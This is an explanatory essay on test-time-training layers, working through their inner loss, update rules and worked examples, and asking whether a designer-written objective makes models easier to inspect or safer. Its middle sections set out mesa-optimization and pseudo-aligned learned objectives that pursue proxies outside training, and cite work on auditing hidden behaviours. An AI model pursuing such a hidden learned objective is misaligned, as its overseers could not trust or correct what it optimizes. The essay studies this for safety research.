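# The inner loss of test-time-training layers as an explicit goal fixed by designers

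## What test-time-training layers are and why their written loss bears on safety

A test-time-training layer (TTT layer) is a part of a neural network whose memory is itself a small model. As the network processes a text, the layer keeps training the small model on that text, and the small model's weights store what the layer carries forward. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design under this name. The designers of a TTT layer write down a loss, a formula that measures how badly the small model is doing, and the layer keeps using this loss after the full network has been trained and released. In most neural networks, any goals the finished network has lie somewhere in millions or billions of trained weights, and nobody wrote them. For AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, this contrast raises the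 questions of whether a goal is easier to inspect when it is written in code and whether the system around it is any safer.

### A memory made of weights

A sequence model takes in a sequence and produces an output at every position. For a language model, the sequence is text divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a prediction of the next token. Predicting page 40 of a novel well requires information from earlier pages, which a layer keeps in its hidden state. Sun and colleagues describe every such layer by a starting state, a rule that updates the state when a token arrives, and a rule that computes the output from the state. In self-attention, the central component of the Transformer architecture behind most large language models, the update rule just appends the new token's data to a list. This loses nothing, but the list grows with the text, and so does the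 work per token. A recurrent layer has a state of fixed size, so the work per token stays constant, but the layer has to compress thousands of tokens into that state.

TTT layers are recurrent layers that compress text in an unusual way. Sun and colleagues start from the observation that ordinary training compresses a vast body of text into a fixed number of weights. The same procedure, on a far smaller scale, might compress one document into the weights of a small model. Each gradient step changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate scales the change. The loss in a TTT layer is self-supervised, which means that the right answers come from the text itself and no person has to label anything.

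For each token, the layer computes three vectors (lists of numbers) by multiplying the token's representation by three learned matrices. They are called the key, value and query, names taken from self-attention. The key goes into the small model, and the loss measures how badly the output matches the value. A gradient step improves the match. The layer then feeds the query to the small model and passes the result to the rest of the network. Suppose that in a contract, the key encodes a tenant's name and the value encodes the tenant's address. After the step, the small model returns something nearer to the address when given the name. Twenty pages later, a query that resembles the name retrieves an approximation of the address. Real keys and values may not divide this neatly, because training produces whatever vectors are useful.

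The design works well enough that people keep building on it. Sun and colleagues trained language models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and tested them on book passages of up to 32,000 tokens. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, kept falling throughout the passages, while for Mamba, a modern recurrent design, it stopped falling after about 16,000 tokens. Dalal, Koceja and colleagues (2025), in *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training*, added TTT layers to a video generator with 5 billion parameters and generated minute-long cartoons from written storyboards. The language models in recent papers are still small. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) tests models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Test-Time Training*, compare models of 124 million and 760 million. These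 results may not carry over to the much larger systems that safety researchers worry about most.

### Two loops

A network with TTT layers contains one optimization inside another. The outer loop is ordinary training of the whole network, usually on next-token prediction over a large collection of text. It adjusts the slow weights (θ), which include the three matrices that produce keys, values and queries, and usually the small model's starting weights. The inner loop trains the small model within a single sequence by adjusting the fast weights (W). *Test-Time Training Done Right* (2025) likewise describes fast weights as changing during both training and inference (the use of a trained network), while slow weights stay frozen during inference.

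| | Inner loop | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that change | fast weights (W) | slow weights (θ) |
| Loss | inner loss | outer loss, usually next-token prediction |
| Data | the sequence at hand | the whole training collection |
| When it runs | in training and in use | in training only |
| What remains afterwards | nothing; W returns to its starting values | θ, fixed from then on |

The two loops are linked because each inner gradient step is differentiable. The outer loop can therefore compute how a change to that step would have changed the final prediction. This requires gradients of gradients, a known technique from meta-learning, the study of systems that learn how to learn. The outer loop uses these gradients to adjust the slow weights until the inner steps store information that helps later predictions. Cai and colleagues write that "the two loops optimize different quantities".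 The inner loss determines each write to memory, while the outer loss determines which ways of writing and reading are useful for prediction.

Two facts about the inner loop matter for safety. It keeps running in deployment, after the outer loop has ended and can no longer correct it. Its results also last only for the current sequence. In the models of Cai and colleagues, the fast weights return to their learned starting values before the next sequence begins.

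Designers write different inner losses. A primer from NVIDIA distinguishes layers that bind keys to values from layers that take their inner gradient from the final task. The key-value kind is still in use. *ParaTTT* (2026) trains its memory on the squared difference between the value and the small model's output on the key, and Cai and colleagues use an inner product of the same two vectors. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) instead uses next-token prediction, the usual training task for language models, as the inner loss.

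### Objectives that training finds

Alignment researchers had a reason to care about optimization inside networks before TTT layers existed. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) supplied the vocabulary for describing it. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Good results alone do not make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

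Ordinary training is an optimizer in this sense, since gradient descent searches through possible weights for those with a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If training produces a network that also runs its own search, for example over possible plans, because searching helps it score well, that network is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", as the counterpart of "meta"). The criterion by which it selects its outputs is its mesa-objective. Programmers write only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever the base optimizer found that produced good performance in training.

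The two objectives can differ because training scores a network's behaviour, not the criterion behind it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a button that switches on a lamp after ten seconds, in a training environment with no other source of light. A system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight behave identically there, so a reward for lamplight favours neither. In their maze example, every door in training is red, so a reward for reaching doors also fits an agent that heads for red things. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, where the agent would navigate competently to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not robustly elsewhere.

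Another reason to expect a mismatch is that proxies take less computation to pursue. Pursuing an objective such as "spread your genes" directly would take a lot of computation, because a child would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing in twenty years. Evolution produced creatures that avoid pain and seek food, which is much easier to compute and usually served the same end in the environment of early humans. Hubinger and colleagues expect similar pressure towards proxies in complex training environments. They offer evolution only as an analogy, and they wrote in 2019 that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. They named the problem of closing the gap between base objective and mesa-objective "inner alignment". Outer alignment is the older problem of choosing a base objective that matches what the programmers intend.

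There is some evidence that training can produce a modest form of optimization inside a model. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers to predict synthetic sequences from simple dynamical systems. Inside the trained networks they found a mechanism that no one had built in, spread over several layers, which behaves like gradient-based fitting of a small predictive model to the sequence so far. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves a more qualified result for a one-layer linear model. Training arrives at such a mechanism under a particular condition on the data, but in general the trained model does not perform plain gradient descent on the least-squares problem. Neither result settles much about large language models trained on human text.

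Even when a network has learned an objective, researchers still have to find it. *Trying to isolate objectives*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one researcher's attempts, including mistakes, to locate the structure in a reinforcement-learning network that corresponds to its objective. The broader problem of finding out what a model has learned remains, and *AuditBench* (2026) evaluates techniques for auditing models with hidden behaviours.

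### The hopeful claim

A TTT layer performs optimization while the network is in use, but people put the optimizer there, and anyone with the code can read its objective. An engineer can compute the loss at any token, before and after an update, and see whether it went down. This doesn't require interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks). Von Oswald and colleagues make a related observation in the 2023 paper, where they also design a layer with a built-in least-squares objective. They write that the layer's keys and values receive "a precise, interpretable role" as inputs and targets of an internal model. If networks are going to optimize something internally anyway, one might well prefer that they do it in a component that people built and labelled.

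An objective can be explicit, narrow or designer-fixed without being all three. It is explicit if it is written in the code as a formula, narrow if it refers to few things, and designer-fixed if people chose it and training cannot change it. The squared-difference loss is narrow because it refers only to the small model's output and one other vector computed from the same token. It contains no term for a user's reaction or any other effect of the text. A reward for maximizing a company's profits would be explicit and designer-fixed but very broad. The least-squares fitting that von Oswald and colleagues found in trained Transformers is narrow, but nobody chose it or wrote it into those networks.

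The last of these properties is doubtful for TTT layers. The designers write the formula, but the vectors that fill it come from matrices that the outer loop trains. Sun and colleagues intended this, because they preferred learning the inner task to handcrafting it. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025), which presents a later design of the same family, links its layer to the work of Hubinger and colleagues and remarks that training discovers the test-time objectives, though not the optimizers. On that description, a TTT layer sits between the cases, because its search procedure is hand-built but part of its objective is learned.

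Whether an explicit objective makes a model easier to inspect is also a separate question from whether it makes the model safer. A process is easier to inspect when people can find out what it optimizes with less work and more reliably, but safety depends on the conduct of the whole model. An explicit objective improves safety only to the extent that it governs the conduct people worry about. Ordinary language models show that an explicit objective may do little for safety. Their designers also choose the outer loss and write it in the code, but the inner alignment problem still arises because the finished network no longer uses that loss when it produces an output.

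The inner loss of a TTT layer is better in one respect, because it acts during use, but it acts on a memory. The network's outputs also depend on all the slow weights, which the outer loop selected for good predictions, and a written loss in one component does not prevent a learned objective from forming elsewhere. Extra memory might make such an objective slightly more likely. Hubinger and colleagues list the ability to save and recall information among the conditions that favour mesa-optimization, and their extreme case is a network that keeps its state from one episode to the next. A TTT layer whose fast weights reset after every sequence is far from that extreme.

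To assess the hopeful claim, we first have to examine the loss as designers write it and the update it causes. We then consider what designers fixed and what training learned, how broad different inner losses are, and the awkward possibility that the same layer can be written with no loss at all. Experiments can then test whether the model depends on the loss going down, and whether an observer can learn anything useful by watching the loss and the fast weights while the model runs. We leave the safety claims until last because they depend on all of these answers.

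## Writing out the loss and the update it causes

Sun and colleagues build up the inner loss in stages, and their first version contains nothing learned. The memory is a small model f with weights W. The token at position t reaches the layer as a vector xₜ, and the small model has to reproduce that vector. Plain copying would be too easy, so the small model receives only a corrupted copy, written x̃ₜ:

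ℓ(W; xₜ) = ‖f(x̃ₜ; W) − xₜ‖²

The double bars with the square mean the squared difference in each entry, summed over all entries. A loss of zero would be a perfect reconstruction. To fill in what the corruption removed, the small model has to learn how the entries of x tend to go together. W comes before the semicolon because it is the only thing the inner loop may change.

The update is one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, and the layer then computes its output zₜ from the new weights:

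Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)

zₜ = f(xₜ; Wₜ)

The symbol ∇ℓ denotes the gradient of the loss with respect to W, which serves as the layer's memory. Tokens that produce a larger gradient change W more. The layer updates W on each token before computing that token's output, so the output already reflects the update.

In the second version, learned matrices take over. The corruption becomes a projection θ_K xₜ, which has fewer entries than xₜ. Perhaps not everything in a token is worth remembering, so the target becomes another projection, θ_V xₜ. These are the key k and the value v:

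ℓ(W; xₜ) = ‖f(θ_K xₜ; W) − θ_V xₜ‖² = ‖f(k; W) − v‖²

The small model now takes inputs with fewer entries than xₜ, so the old output rule no longer fits. A third matrix supplies the query q, and the output becomes:

zₜ = f(θ_Q xₜ; Wₜ) = f(q; Wₜ)

The matrix θ_Q appears in the output rule but not in the loss. The loss measures how the small model responds to keys, while the rest of the network receives the small model's responses to queries. If the queries were very different from the keys, the small model could have a low loss and still be useless as a memory.

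Sun and colleagues try two small models. In TTT-Linear, f multiplies its input by a square matrix W. In TTT-MLP, f is a two-layer network with a smooth nonlinear function between the layers and a hidden layer four times as wide as the input. Both versions include a normalization step and a shortcut around the small model, and these change the loss.

### Two writes to one key

Without those additions, the arithmetic can easily be done by hand in two dimensions. Let f(k) = Wk, with W = 0 at the start, and let the first token have key (1,0) and value (0,1). The small model returns (0,0), so the loss is 0² + 1² = 1. The gradient is 2(Wk − v)kᵀ, a matrix that multiplies each entry of the error by each entry of the key. The second entry of this key is zero, so only the first column of W can change, and that column is also the output for this key.

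With a step of 0.25, the first column becomes (0, 0.5). The output moves halfway to the value, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.25.

A later token has the same key but the value (1, 0), as when a contract gives a tenant's address and later corrects it. The memory returns (0, 0.5), so the error is (−1, 0.5) and the loss is 1.25. The step adds 0.5 to the first entry and subtracts 0.25 from the second, which changes the output to (0.5, 0.25) and reduces the loss on the new pair to 0.3125. The new value now contributes more to the output than the old one, whose contribution has halved.

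Reading with the query (1, 0) returns (0.5, 0.25). The query (0.8, 0.6), which partly resembles the key, returns 0.8 times as much, (0.4, 0.2). The query (0, 1) returns (0, 0) because neither write changed the second column.

*ParaTTT* states the general rule for a linear memory, which engineers have known since 1960 as the delta rule:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

The first term removes part of what the memory holds along the key, and the second writes the new value. For a key of length one, β is the fraction of the gap that a single write closes. In the example, β is 0.5, twice the step of 0.25, because differentiating a square produces a factor of two.

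### The same writes with a dot-product loss

Many TTT layers replace the squared difference by a negative inner product:

ℓ(W) = −⟨v, Wk⟩

The loss falls as the output's component in the direction of the value grows. For a linear model, its gradient is −vkᵀ, so each step adds ηvkᵀ to the weights, whatever they already hold. With a step size of 0.5, the first write gives the same memory as before because an empty memory has nothing to subtract, but the second write gives a different one.

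| | Squared error, step 0.25 | Dot product, step 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the key after writing (0,1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Loss on that pair, before and after | 1 → 0.25 | 0 → −0.5 |
| Output for the key after writing (1,0) | (0.5, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Loss on that pair, before and after | 1.25 → 0.3125 | 0 → −0.5 |

Under the dot-product loss, the old association stays at full strength and the memory holds both values equally.

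Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, simulated this conflict with vectors of 128 entries. Each trial wrote an old value and then a new one to a noisy copy of the same key, and read the result with the clean key. The score was the cosine similarity of the output to the new value minus its similarity to the old one. With the delta rule at full step size, the score averaged 0.999 without noise, 0.738 at a noise level of 0.05 and 0.128 at 0.20. With additive writes, it stayed within 0.001 of zero at every noise level. The advantage of the squared error therefore depends on the second key being close to the first.

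It also depends on the step size β. Hu calculates that after r writes of the old value and then r writes of the new one, all with the same unit-length key, the memory returns (1 − q)(q·v_old + v_new), where q = (1 − β)ʳ. With one write of each, β = 0.5 gives the (0.5, 0.25) of the example. At β = 0.01, the old value's weight would be 99% of the new value's, and the two losses could hardly be told apart from the memory's output. The number of writes needed to displace an old value grows roughly as 1/β.

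Unlike squared error, the dot-product loss has no lower bound for a linear model with unconstrained weights. If the layer repeatedly writes the value (0,1) to the key (1,0), training on squared error moves the second entry of the output through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 towards 1. Training on the dot-product loss moves it through 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The output matches the value when the dot-product loss is −1, but overshooting to (0,2) lowers the loss to −2. An engineer can therefore tell from a squared error of zero that the small model returned the value, but can't tell this from a dot-product loss of −2 alone.

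The contrast is less clear when the small model is nonlinear. Hu points out that the derivative of the dot-product loss with respect to the output is still −v, with no error term, but the gradient for the weights can depend on their current values. The claim that the write does not depend on what is stored holds for a linear model, or for a linear last layer whose inputs stay fixed.

### One step, taken sixteen tokens at a time

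A TTT layer takes one gradient step per token to reduce its inner loss, without fully minimizing it. In the example, the W that minimizes the loss on the second pair would return (1,0), but the layer stops at (0.5, 0.25). It never compares candidate settings of W to find the one with the lowest loss.

In trained models, the steps look much shorter than in the example. The scripts in *ttt lm jax*, the released training code, set a base step of 1 for TTT-Linear and 0.1 for TTT-MLP, but learned factors then scale it down. In two released TTT-Linear models, Hu recorded the step multiplied by the squared length of the key, which corresponds to β in the plain delta rule. The layer medians ranged from about 0.001 to 0.042. These values do not directly give the speed of forgetting, because the released loss is not the plain squared error.

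Sun and colleagues plotted how one update step changes the loss in a network of 125 million parameters, averaged over test sequences of 2,048 tokens. The step lowers the loss on the current token but does not bring it to zero. The updated weights also outperform the starting weights on the same token by more as the sequence goes on, so the gains from the small steps accumulate. In the middle layers, all the loss curves rise along the sequence because the token vectors grow longer, but the gap between starting and updated weights still widens. Looking only at the raw loss in those layers could therefore give the false impression that the memory was getting worse.

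Getting closer to the minimum is not obviously desirable either. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) reports that extra inner steps improved the inner loss but made the models worse at their task. The paper uses this observation, among others, to dispute that the inner loop works by memorizing at all.

The update rule has another complication, which comes from hardware. Strictly, the gradient for each token depends on the weights left by the token before it, so a processor would have to compute the gradients one after another. Sun and colleagues instead divide the sequence into mini-batches of 16 tokens. For every token in a mini-batch, the layer computes the gradient at the weights that the previous mini-batch left behind:

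Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓ(W_start; xₜ)

Here W_start denotes those earlier weights. Each token still gets its own Wₜ, which includes the updates from earlier tokens, but the gradients are slightly out of date.

This changes the worked example if the two conflicting tokens fall into the same mini-batch. The layer computes both errors at W = 0, so the second write subtracts nothing, and the key returns (0.5, 0.5). The dot-product loss would give the same result, even though this layer uses the squared error. If 16 copies of the first pair fill one mini-batch, each copy adds 0.5 to the second entry of the output, which ends at 8, and the squared error rises from 1 to 49. Taken one token at a time, the same 16 steps would have reduced the error almost to zero. Trained layers avoid this by taking short steps, but the formula alone does not guarantee that an update lowers the loss.

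Mini-batch size also greatly affects performance. When Sun and colleagues replaced one batch of 2,048 tokens with mini-batches of 16, perplexity in their smallest model fell from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest gain among the changes they tested. They found that even smaller mini-batches improve prediction but slow the model down.

LaCT, the large-chunk design from *Test-Time Training Done Right*, adds up the losses over a whole chunk, 512 tokens in the experiments of *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training*, and makes a single update for all of them. In the language models described there, every token in a chunk reads from the weights that the previous chunk left, so the memory contains nothing from the current chunk, and a separate attention mechanism with a short window has to cover it. LaCT thus reads from the memory before writing to it, the reverse of the order in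 the original layer, and Cai and colleagues note that the last chunk of a text needs no write.

### What the loss refers to

Sun and colleagues publish a short program for the naive layer. The layer's entire objective is a loss function of about five lines, which takes the small model and the current token's vector and returns the squared difference between f(k; W) and v.

The inner loss does not include any later tokens, even the next one, which the whole network is trained to predict. It also doesn't measure whether that prediction was right. It has no term for the user or anything else outside the sequence, so its gradient cannot steer the layer towards pleasing a reader.

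The loss at each step also leaves out earlier tokens, except through their effect on W. In the worked example, the second write raised the squared error on the first pair from 0.25 to 0.8125, but the second token's loss did not include that error. A sequence of steps that each lower their own loss may therefore leave the memory worse on most of the pairs written to it, depending on how the keys overlap.

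In every layer but the first, the vector xₜ is the output of earlier layers and may already contain information from many preceding tokens. If a user has written angrily for three pages, some trace of the anger could be in the key or the value. The formula names only a few things, but what its vectors encode depends on the learned matrices and the layers below them.

### What the released code computes

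The loss above is not literally what the released TTT-Linear layer computes. Hu went through the reference implementation and found two differences. The code first forms the small model's output, z = Wk plus a bias, and then applies layer normalization: it subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. The target is not the value but the value minus the key. Written LN for the normalization, the loss is:

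ℓ = ½‖LN(z) − (v − k)‖²

This is consistent with the paper. In their implementation details, Sun and colleagues define the full small model as f(x) = x + LN(Wx), where the added x is the shortcut. Substituting this into the loss formula gives k + LN(Wk) − v, and grouping k with v gives the target in the code, v − k. But the definition of f is several pages away from the loss, and a reader who combined the loss formula with "a linear model" would reconstruct the wrong objective.

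In the worked example, the plain linear model returned (0, 0.5) after the first write and had a loss of 0.25. With all gains at one and all offsets at zero, layer normalization turns that output into (−1, 1), which matches the target, (0, 1) − (1, 0). The released loss for the same weights is zero, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that the code adds to avoid dividing by zero. An output of (0, 5) would also give a loss of zero, because normalization discards the overall size. Using two dimensions exaggerates the effect, since the normalized vector can then take only two values, but the loss is insensitive to the output's size in higher dimensions too.

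With equal gains and no offsets, every normalized output has the same length. When the square is expanded, the squared lengths of the output and target are therefore constants, and W can affect only −⟨LN(z), v − k⟩. The released squared error thus starts training as a dot-product loss on a normalized output. Hu proves the corresponding result for the gradient: the part that comes from the prediction cancels at the released initial settings, again up to the tiny constant. Training can make the gains unequal, which brings that part back, and how much it then matters has to be measured. The rest of the gradient still depends on W through the normalization, so the write does not become a plain addition. Because the normalized output cannot grow, the loss is also bounded below, unlike the linear dot-product loss.

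In other TTT layers, the loss is a setting. According to Hu, LaCT and ViTTT, a design for images, both use the dot-product loss in the configurations that Liu and colleagues studied, though LaCT's code can apply others. *ViT³* (2025), the paper that introduced ViTTT, compares several inner losses. It divides the dot-product loss by the number of tokens and by the square root of the vector length, and it halves the squared error. It also calculates how strongly a change in the value alters the error signal at the output, and gets the same result for both losses. This agrees with the example, where the first writes matched and the updates differed only in whether they subtracted the existing output.

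The loss has no lower bound, and the layer keeps optimizing it during use, but other parts of the update limit how far it can fall in practice. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) describes how LaCT rescales the fast weights to a fixed size after each update. *Recurrent Point Transformer via Test-Time Training* (2026), which uses a LaCT layer as the memory for a three-dimensional scene, also scales every key and query to length one. Because the weights and keys are bounded, so are the output and its inner product with a given value. This limit comes from the normalization and does not appear in the loss. *ParaTTT* similarly moves the weights part of the way back to their starting values before each gradient step, so its memory fades by a rule that is not part of its loss.

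The sign of the update step can also be a setting. The ViTTT code that Hu inspected has an option that reverses the gradients in one branch of the small model, so that branch does gradient ascent on its loss while a second branch, which has a convolution, still does gradient descent. The option doesn't change the loss function.

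## Sorting what designers fixed from what training learned

An engineer can look up the sign of an inner step or the form of the loss in the source code or a configuration file. For the matrices θ_K and θ_V, the code gives only the size, and the outer loop sets the entries during training. The table sorts the ingredients of the inner objective in TTT-Linear.

| Ingredient | In TTT-Linear | Set by |
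|---|---|---|
| Form of the loss | squared difference between output and value | designers |
| Type of small model | one square matrix, with normalization and a shortcut | designers |
| Optimizer | plain gradient descent | designers |
| Number and timing of steps | one per token, with gradients computed 16 tokens at a time | designers |
| Largest possible step size | 1 | designers |
| Type of projection | linear maps to shorter vectors | designers |
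| Key projection θ_K | what the small model receives | outer loop |
| Value projection θ_V | what it should return | outer loop |
| Query projection θ_Q | how the network reads from it (not in the loss) | outer loop |
| Starting weights W₀ | the same for every sequence | outer loop |
| Step size for each token | a factor between 0 and 1, computed from the token | outer loop |
| Gains and offsets of the normalization | part of the small model's output | outer loop |
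| Token vectors xₜ | output of the layers below | outer loop and the text |
| Current weights W | the memory itself | inner loop |

The step-size factor comes from a learned vector θ_lr. A token whose factor is close to zero barely changes the memory. The outer loop therefore influences which tokens affect the memory, as well as what the layer keeps of them.

Sun and colleagues describe the parameters of the outer loop as hyperparameters of the inner loop, settings that stay constant while the inner loop learns. In most machine learning, people choose the hyperparameters, but here training sets many of them. In the naive program that accompanies the paper, a class called Task contains both the loss function and the three projections, and training the network adjusts the projections.

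### Where designers draw the line

In the language models of Cai and colleagues, designers still chose the optimizer, but training determines more of its settings. Slow weights also predict the momentum, the share of earlier updates that carries over into the present one. One version has a pool of small models, and a learned router selects which of them receives each write and how strongly.

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2026) kept more control in *TTT in VLA Models*, which adds TTT layers to vision-language-action models. These models turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. One version fixes the inner step size at 1. Another combines a base value of 0.03 with a learned coefficient, caps the result at 0.05 and limits the size of the whole update. They also decided by hand which tokens may write to memory. Tokens for the robot's state can write, as can a few extra tokens that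 gather information from the current input, but tokens for planned actions can only read. This rule restricts what the memory can contain, and people can state it before training begins.

Designers also fix some settings for reasons that have little to do with the memory's goal. *Test-Time Training Done Right* reports that layers that update every 16 or 64 tokens often use less than 5% of a processor's computing capacity. It therefore uses chunks of 2,000 to 1 million tokens, a range chosen largely to suit the hardware.

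Training can sometimes change the effect of an ingredient that designers fixed. *ViT³* shows that, for a linear small model with squared error, multiplying the step size by some number has the same effect as multiplying the keys and values by that number's square root. If designers fix the step size at 1, the outer loop can get the effect of 0.25 by halving every key and value. *ViT³* adds that such a rescaling may be hard to learn in practice, so the fixed step size still matters, though it isn't a strict limit.

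### Why the designers left the task to training

Sun and colleagues deliberately left the projections to be learned. They call the self-supervised task arguably the most important part of test-time training, because it determines what kind of features the small model learns from a text. They wanted the layer's output to help with language modelling, so instead of handcrafting a task "from human priors", they optimized it for next-token prediction. Each setting of the three projections defines a slightly different task, and on their account the outer loop selects one from this family.

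Sun and colleagues chose the family of inner losses, and fairly casually. They used linear projections for simplicity and suggest that others try more flexible transformations or larger families. They write that it would be "a big coincidence" if their first attempt turned out to be the best.

This reasoning is sensible if the aim is good prediction. It also means that nobody decides what the memory should be for, beyond being useful to the rest of the network.

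### One token, three targets

Take a token vector with two entries, x = (3, −2), and a small model that multiplies its input by a single number w, which starts at 0. The key projection adds the two entries, so k = 1. The loss is (wk − v)² and the step size is 0.25. Three versions of the layer differ only in their value projection:

| θ_V | Value v | Loss before the step | w after the step | Loss after the step |
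|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 9 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| (0, 1) | −2 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the first entry reflects how formal the text is and the second how angry the writer sounds. The memory then moves towards recording formality with the first projection and anger with the second, and it stores nothing with the third. The same line of code defines the loss in all three cases. If a company retrained its model and θ_V moved from (1, 0) to (0, 1), someone comparing the source code of the two releases would find no change in the inner loss.

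If the inner loop could adjust θ_V, it could reach the lowest possible loss by making every target zero, but this would produce the worst memory. The design prevents this by training the projections only on the outer loss. The outer loop would settle on an all-zero projection only if remembering something about the token did not improve prediction.

Even the effect of a zero target depends on the form of loss that the designers chose. If the memory already holds w = 1.5 when the token arrives, squared error reduces it to 0.75, so the projection erases part of what was stored. With a dot-product loss, the same projection would leave w at 1.5. Someone who inspected only the learned matrix could not tell which of these happens.

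The form of the loss also affects whether training can choose the content. With squared error, raising the value from 3 to 3.1 raises the updated w from 1.5 to 1.55. This changes what the network later reads from memory, so the outer loop can determine whether a larger value would have helped. With the absolute difference |wk − v|, the gradient at w = 0 is −1 whether the value is 3 or 3.1. The updated w is therefore 0.25 in both cases, and the outer loop gets no information about how to improve θ_V.

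*ViT³* derives this in general and tests it in an image classifier whose attention layers were replaced by TTT layers. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, accuracy was 79.2% with squared error, 78.9% with the dot product and 76.5% with the absolute difference. The network using the absolute difference did perhaps surprisingly well, given that its value projection received almost no training signal. This hints that a target can be useful without being learned very carefully. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning the target, because the absolute difference also makes the write insensitive to the size of the error.

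### From rotated photographs to learned projections

Test-time training predates TTT layers, and in its early form people chose the whole training task. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020) wanted image classifiers to handle pictures unlike their training data, such as blurred or noisy ones. Because a test picture has no label to learn from, they rotated it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the network to predict the angle.

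The network had a shared lower part and two branches, one for naming the object and one for predicting the picture's rotation angle. Ordinary training used both tasks at once. For each test picture, the standard method took ten gradient steps on the rotation task, with a learning rate of 0.001, to adjust the shared part. It then used the adjusted weights to name the object and discarded them afterwards.

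Test-time training raised average accuracy on video frames from seven classes of object to 45.2%, from 42.4% for a network that had trained on both tasks but stayed fixed during testing. The gains varied by class. Accuracy on ships rose to 77.8%, from 66.7% for a network trained only to recognize objects. On airplanes, joint training achieved the full gain without any test-time steps. Sun and colleagues suggest that rotation is a more meaningful task for ships and dogs than for airplanes. Readers can judge that explanation by looking at the pictures, because the task the network was practising is easy to understand.

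*Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) criticizes the rotation task as limited in generality. It can be too hard, and for outdoor scenes it can be too easy, since finding the horizon may be enough. In the replacement task, the network learns to fill in the 75% of a picture's patches that have been hidden. This task is broader, but people still chose it, and they could still see its target.

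Other researchers had meanwhile begun to use training to determine parts of such tasks. In *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019), which does not involve training at test time, a system learns to generate auxiliary-task labels, and another learning procedure then uses those labels. *MT3* (2021) does train at test time, and its outer loop learns starting weights from which a few inner steps are helpful. People still chose its inner loss, a standard one that compares a network's representations of altered copies of an image.

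Sun and colleagues combined these ideas in the 2023 paper *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, whose title the 2024 paper on TTT layers for language extends. They call two tasks "aligned", in a sense unrelated to AI alignment, if getting better at one also improves performance on the other. In their view, researchers had relied on ingenuity and trial and error to find aligned tasks, and ingenuity does not scale with more data and computing power. They therefore had the outer loop learn the task, by training it on how well the network classified images after the inner steps.

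The 2023 loss has the whole token vector as its target, but training determines which part of the token goes into memory. The small model's output passes through a decoder before it is compared with the token, and the outer loop trains that decoder. In the simplest linear case, with a memory that starts at zero, the first step writes the token as projected by the decoder's matrix, which plays exactly the role of θ_V in the 2024 loss. Training's role is easier to see in the 2024 loss because the learned projection appears in the formula, while the 2023 loss looks more like something a person fixed.

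The 2023 paper argues for learned tasks but does not test them against handcrafted ones. Its experiments compare TTT layers with attention layers, and its ablations vary the starting weights and the normalization but not the task. On ImageNet pictures cut into 196 patches, a TTT layer with a two-layer network as its small model reached 74.6% accuracy, against 73.0% for plain linear attention and 76.5% for self-attention. When every pixel was a token (50,176 per image), the same type of layer reached 61.9% and plain linear attention 49.9%, while self-attention did not fit in memory.

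These results are evidence about the choice of small model, but both sides of the comparison used learned tasks, because the linear attention layers also had learned projections. Measuring the effect of learning the task would require keeping the network the same and replacing the learned projections with ones that people designed. Without that experiment, we don't know how much accuracy a developer would give up by using a task that people had chosen, which is the tradeoff that matters for safety.

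In their 2023 paper, Sun and colleagues contrast their method with earlier work on Transformers that carry out known procedures such as linear regression. They acknowledge that their inner objective is mostly learned and that their inner loop is "less interpretable but more practical".

Designers don't choose what a TTT layer's target encodes, and learned projections are only one reason. The target is also computed from a vector inside the network, whereas a rotation angle or a missing patch is visible in the picture. Designers could fix θ_V as the identity matrix, which leaves that vector unchanged, but the layer would then have to reproduce a vector whose encoding was still learned by the layers below.

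### What people can say about the goal, and when

Before training, a designer knows that the inner loss will compare the small model's output with a linear projection of one token's vector. The designer also knows the projection's length (64 entries for each small model in one of the robot designs of Zhou and colleagues), which tokens can write, and which outer loss will shape the projections. But the projections have not yet been trained, so there is no fact about which features the finished layer will store.

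A network will also have many inner objectives. The robot design just mentioned has 16 small models per layer, each with its own keys and values, so a network with 18 such layers would have 288 different learned targets under one loss formula. Cai and colleagues instead let all layers write to one shared memory, but each layer keeps its own projections. The shared weights then receive the sum of the gradients from every layer's version of the task.

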